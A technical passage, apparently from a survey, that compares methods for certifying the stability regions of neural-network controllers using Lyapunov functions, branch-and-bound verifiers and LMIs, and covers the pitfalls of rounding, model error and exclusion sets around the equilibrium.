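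The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of state variables, so tighter bounds on each piece help. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* uses Taylor expansions with proven limits on the second or third derivative. If a bound uses the gradient at the centre of a piece, its error shrinks with the square of the piece's width, so halving the width cuts the error to a quarter, compared with a half for a plain interval bound.

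### The 78-fold comparison

In the method of Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, the verifier handles the sine, the saturation and the neurons exactly, and a quadratic constraint describes only the unknown block. If the magnitude of the block's output $w$ is at most $\alpha$ times that of its input $v$, they write $w=\alpha\tilde wv$ with $\tilde w$ between −1 and 1, and the verifier treats $\tilde w$ as one more variable to split.

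Their certificate is a storage function of the form

$$V(x)=x^\top Px\,\big(1+a\tanh(\psi(x)-\psi(0))\big),$$

where $\psi$ is a neural network and $a$ is 0.5 or 0.25. $V$ is positive by construction. It can't stray far from a quadratic, however. With $a=0.5$ it lies between half and one and a half times $x^\top Px$, so its level sets are ellipsoids that the network can push in or pull out by a factor of at most 1.73 between one direction and another.

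Training adjusts the controller, $V$ and the multipliers together. Each round penalises violations of the conditions at random states and at worst-case states found by projected gradient descent (PGD). A third penalty, applied at chosen states just outside the current region, encourages the region to grow to include them. Once PGD stops finding violations, training moves to a larger box, sized using simulated trajectories that converge from further out. The verifier runs only after training.

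Both examples use a pendulum with a friction coefficient of 0.1, a fifth of the earlier value, and a torque limit of 0.75 Nm, or 1.02 times the strongest pull of gravity. The controller is a recurrent implicit network with two memory states and eight ReLUs. In the first example, a disturbance of up to 0.075 Nm acts on the pendulum, and the certificate bounds the gain from disturbance to state by 100. In the second, the actuator may deviate by up to 25 per cent from the command. The areas are projections onto angle and angular velocity:

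| Method | Area, gain bound | Time (min) | Area, uncertain actuator | Time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMI | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| α,β-CROWN, before training | 8.2 | 9 | 6.0 | 21 |
| $V$ trained | 10.8 | 36 | 7.1 | 106 |
| $V$ and controller trained | 12.5 | 32 | 8.1 | 115 |

The 78-fold gain, from 0.16 to 12.5, comes mostly from the verifier. With the same controller and the same quadratic $V$, replacing quadratic constraints with the exact functions enlarged the region by a factor of 51. Training $V$ contributed another factor of 1.32, and training the controller 1.16. This comparison isolates the verifier's effect, which the earlier pendulum example did not, and shows that nearly all the loss came from the bounds on the sine, the saturation and the neurons.

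The factor of 78 is a poor estimate of how conservative LMI methods are in general, for three reasons. The LMI baseline takes $P$ as given and only finds its largest valid level set, while Yin and colleagues let the solver choose $P$ to make the ellipse large. The given $P$ also came from a design step that ignored saturation, so it suited the final problem poorly. Finally, the factor depends heavily on the property. With the uncertain actuator, the LMI region is five times larger than with the disturbance, and the factor is only 10. The disturbance evidently weakens the LMI test much more than the verifier.

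Part of the difference between the two examples is physical. With the full disturbance pushing outward, the motor can lift a resting pendulum straight back only from within 1.16 rad. With an actuator that delivers 25 per cent too little torque, the limit is 0.87 rad. The proof that the state never leaves the region is more useful than the gain bound of 100, which would allow a root-mean-square state of 7.5 (in rad and rad/s combined) under a constant disturbance of 0.075 Nm.

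PGD also gives an upper limit on what any verifier could certify with the same $V$. Before training, it found violations just above the certified level, and the certified region and the region without known violations both had an area of 8.2. After training, the region without known violations had an area of 13.1, of which the verifier certified 12.5, so a better verifier could certify little more here. Certifying any part of the true region beyond these sets would require a different $V$, and Junnarkar and colleagues don't report a simulated region that would show how large that part is.

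The price is time. The LMI test took about two seconds, and the largest region took 32 minutes on a fast graphics processor.

### Training towards the true boundary

Li and colleagues choose $V$ so that it describes the true region of attraction and not just a part of it. A theorem by Vladimir Zubov makes this possible. Suppose a function $W$ is zero at the equilibrium, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in a set, approaches 1 at the edge of the set, and satisfies

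$$\nabla W(x)^\top f(x)=-\Psi(x)\,(1-W(x))$$

for some positive definite $\Psi$. Then the set is exactly the region of attraction.

For $\dot x=-x+x^3$, the region of attraction is the interval from −1 to 1. With $\Psi=(1+W)x^2$ the solution is

$$W(x)=\frac{x^2}{2-x^2},$$

which does reach 1 at both ends. The level set $W\le0.99$ already covers $|x|\le0.997$.

One solution has a simple meaning. Add up a power of the distance from the equilibrium along the whole trajectory and squeeze the total below 1:

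$$W(x)=\tanh\Big(a\int_0^\infty|x(t)|^p\,dt\Big).$$

If the trajectory never converges, the integral is infinite and $W=1$. During training, Li and colleagues simulate only a short stretch of each trajectory, sometimes 0.01 seconds, and get the rest of the integral from the network's current estimate at the end of that stretch.

The first training stage samples states inside the estimated region as well as states where $W$ is close to 1, and lets the training box grow with the trajectories that converge. The second stage searches for states at which $W$ fails to decrease and trains on them. These are the average volumes over their successful runs, next to the best of three earlier methods:

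| System | States | Earlier | Li and colleagues | Stretch per axis | Final check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 130 | 303 | 1.5 | proof |
| Pendulum, small torque | 2 | 306 | 1,169 | 2.0 | proof |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | 4.3 | proof |
| Planar take-off aircraft | 6 | 50 | 19,100 | 2.7 | PGD |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 45 | 6.6 million | 7.3 | PGD |
| Full quadrotor | 12 | none | 1.2 billion | – | simulation |

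The abstract reports gains of 5 to 150,000 times, but the table shows a gain of only 2.3 times for the double integrator. The largest gains are for systems without a full proof. For the two aircraft with six states, PGD found no violations, which is good evidence but not a certificate. For the full quadrotor, PGD still found violations of the decrease condition, even though every simulated trajectory converged.

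In a separate experiment, the cart-pole and planar quadrotor controllers passed the simulated trajectory test in every run after the first stage alone. None passed the PGD check, and no cart-pole controller passed the formal check. They failed because their $W$ was not yet good enough for a proof, which doesn't mean the controllers themselves were bad.

Verification took 3 to 4 seconds for the systems with two states, while the solver dReal took between two minutes and eleven hours. For the cart-pole, verification took 21 hours, and dReal returned no answer. In continuous time, the verifier must bound the product of the gradient of $W$ and the plant's velocity, and linear bounds on products are loose. For the planar quadrotor, the verifier could prove in 58 hours only that trajectories starting in the level set $W\le0.2$ never leave it, not that they converge.

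The pendulum in this table and the one in Junnarkar and colleagues both have a torque limit of 1.02 times gravity's maximum torque, yet the region here is almost a hundred times larger. Most of the difference comes from disturbances and how angles are counted, not from the method. With that torque limit, the motor can lift an undisturbed pendulum from every position, so a good controller could have an unlimited region. A disturbance of a tenth of the motor's torque reduces the usable torque to 0.92 times gravity's maximum, which causes the limit of 1.16 rad. Li and colleagues also treat angles that differ by full turns as different positions. Their training box grew to ±27.6 rad, more than four turns each way, so the area probably counts many physical positions several times.

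### The neighbourhood of the equilibrium

Branch and bound can't finish at the equilibrium. In the one-neuron example, $0.2x-\tanh(x)$ is zero at $x=0$, so every piece that contains zero has an upper bound of at least zero, no matter how small the piece is. All these methods therefore leave out a small set around the equilibrium.

Junnarkar and colleagues exclude the points where the squared length of the vector of state, block output and disturbance is below about $10^{-3}$, which form a ball of radius 0.03. According to Li and colleagues, Yang and colleagues exclude a small rectangle. Li and colleagues exclude a level set $W\le c_1$. If $W$ decreases everywhere between $c_1$ and a higher level $c_2$, and no trajectory can cross the edge of the box, then every trajectory that starts below $c_2$ enters the excluded set in finite time and stays there. A ball or a rectangle doesn't give this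 guarantee, because a trajectory could leave it again, although only into states where $V$ decreases.

An LMI can cover the excluded set around the equilibrium. The sectors are narrow there, so an ellipsoidal certificate is only slightly conservative, and it doesn't have to extend beyond that set. Hu, Liu and Wang use a quadratic function for this purpose. Junnarkar and colleagues start from an LMI certificate for their initial controller but don't describe a new one for the trained controller.

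The volume of a small excluded set can be hard to measure. Li and colleagues report a volume of 0 for the planar quadrotor's excluded set because none of 50 million random samples fell into it. They draw such samples from the whole training box, and the box they list has a volume of about 4 billion. An excluded set with a volume of 250, the volume of a six-dimensional cube with sides of about 2.5, could receive no samples.

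An earlier verifier for the planar take-off aircraft was meant to skip only states in which all six coordinates were below 0.1, which make up a millionth of the box. Yang and colleagues found that a programming error made it skip every state in which at least one coordinate was below 0.1. These states make up 47 per cent of the box, and a trajectory has to pass through them to reach the equilibrium. After the error was corrected, training no longer succeeded on this system.

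### Rounding and model errors

Solvers accept constraints that hold only to within a tolerance, often around $10^{-8}$. A sum-of-squares solver may well report $(x^2-1)^2-10^{-9}$ as a sum of squares, even though it is negative at $x=\pm1$. An engineer can guard against this by requiring a $Q$ whose smallest eigenvalue is clearly larger than the remaining error in the coefficients, so that $Q$ can absorb the error without becoming indefinite. For an LMI, a margin in the matrix inequality has the same effect.

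Branch and bound has a similar problem, because graphics processors round every intermediate result. This rarely matters when the bounds have a comfortable margin, but in the planar quadrotor proof the verified band ran only from $W=0.2$ to $W=0.2+10^{-5}$. Li and colleagues don't say whether the verifier used single precision. If it did, the band contains only about 670 representable numbers, and rounding errors accumulated through a network could be a noticeable fraction of its width.

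Margins also protect against errors in the model. Suppose $V=x^\top Px$ falls by at least a fraction $\kappa$ per step, as in the condition of Yang and colleagues, and let the real next state differ from the predicted one by $e$. Measured in the norm $\sqrt{x^\top Px}$, the region $V\le\rho$ stays invariant as long as

$$\|e\|_P\le\big(1-\sqrt{1-\kappa}\big)\sqrt\rho.$$

The certificate allows a model error of up to 5 per cent of the region's radius at every step for $\kappa=0.1$, and 0.05 per cent for $\kappa=0.001$. If it requires no decrease, so that the region can extend to the last verifiable state, it allows no model error.

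The errors to cover include ordinary ones such as discretization error. Junnarkar and colleagues use Euler's method with steps of 0.01 seconds. Without control, a small deviation from upright grows 25.5-fold in one second in their model, compared with 26.9-fold in the continuous model. Li and colleagues found a cruder error in an earlier method, whose published controllers didn't output the command that the equilibrium requires. For a double integrator, the command at the origin was 0.37 instead of 0, so the origin wasn't an equilibrium and the certificate proved nothing about it.

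Sometimes the model error is deliberate. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark in which tools must verify a Lyapunov condition for a planar quadrotor on randomly chosen rings $c_1<V(x)<c_2$. Its designers replaced the equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, so that the tools would not have to handle sines and cosines. A tool that verifies the condition proves it for that network, and the result carries over to the quadrotor only if someone also bounds the difference between the network and the equations of motion.
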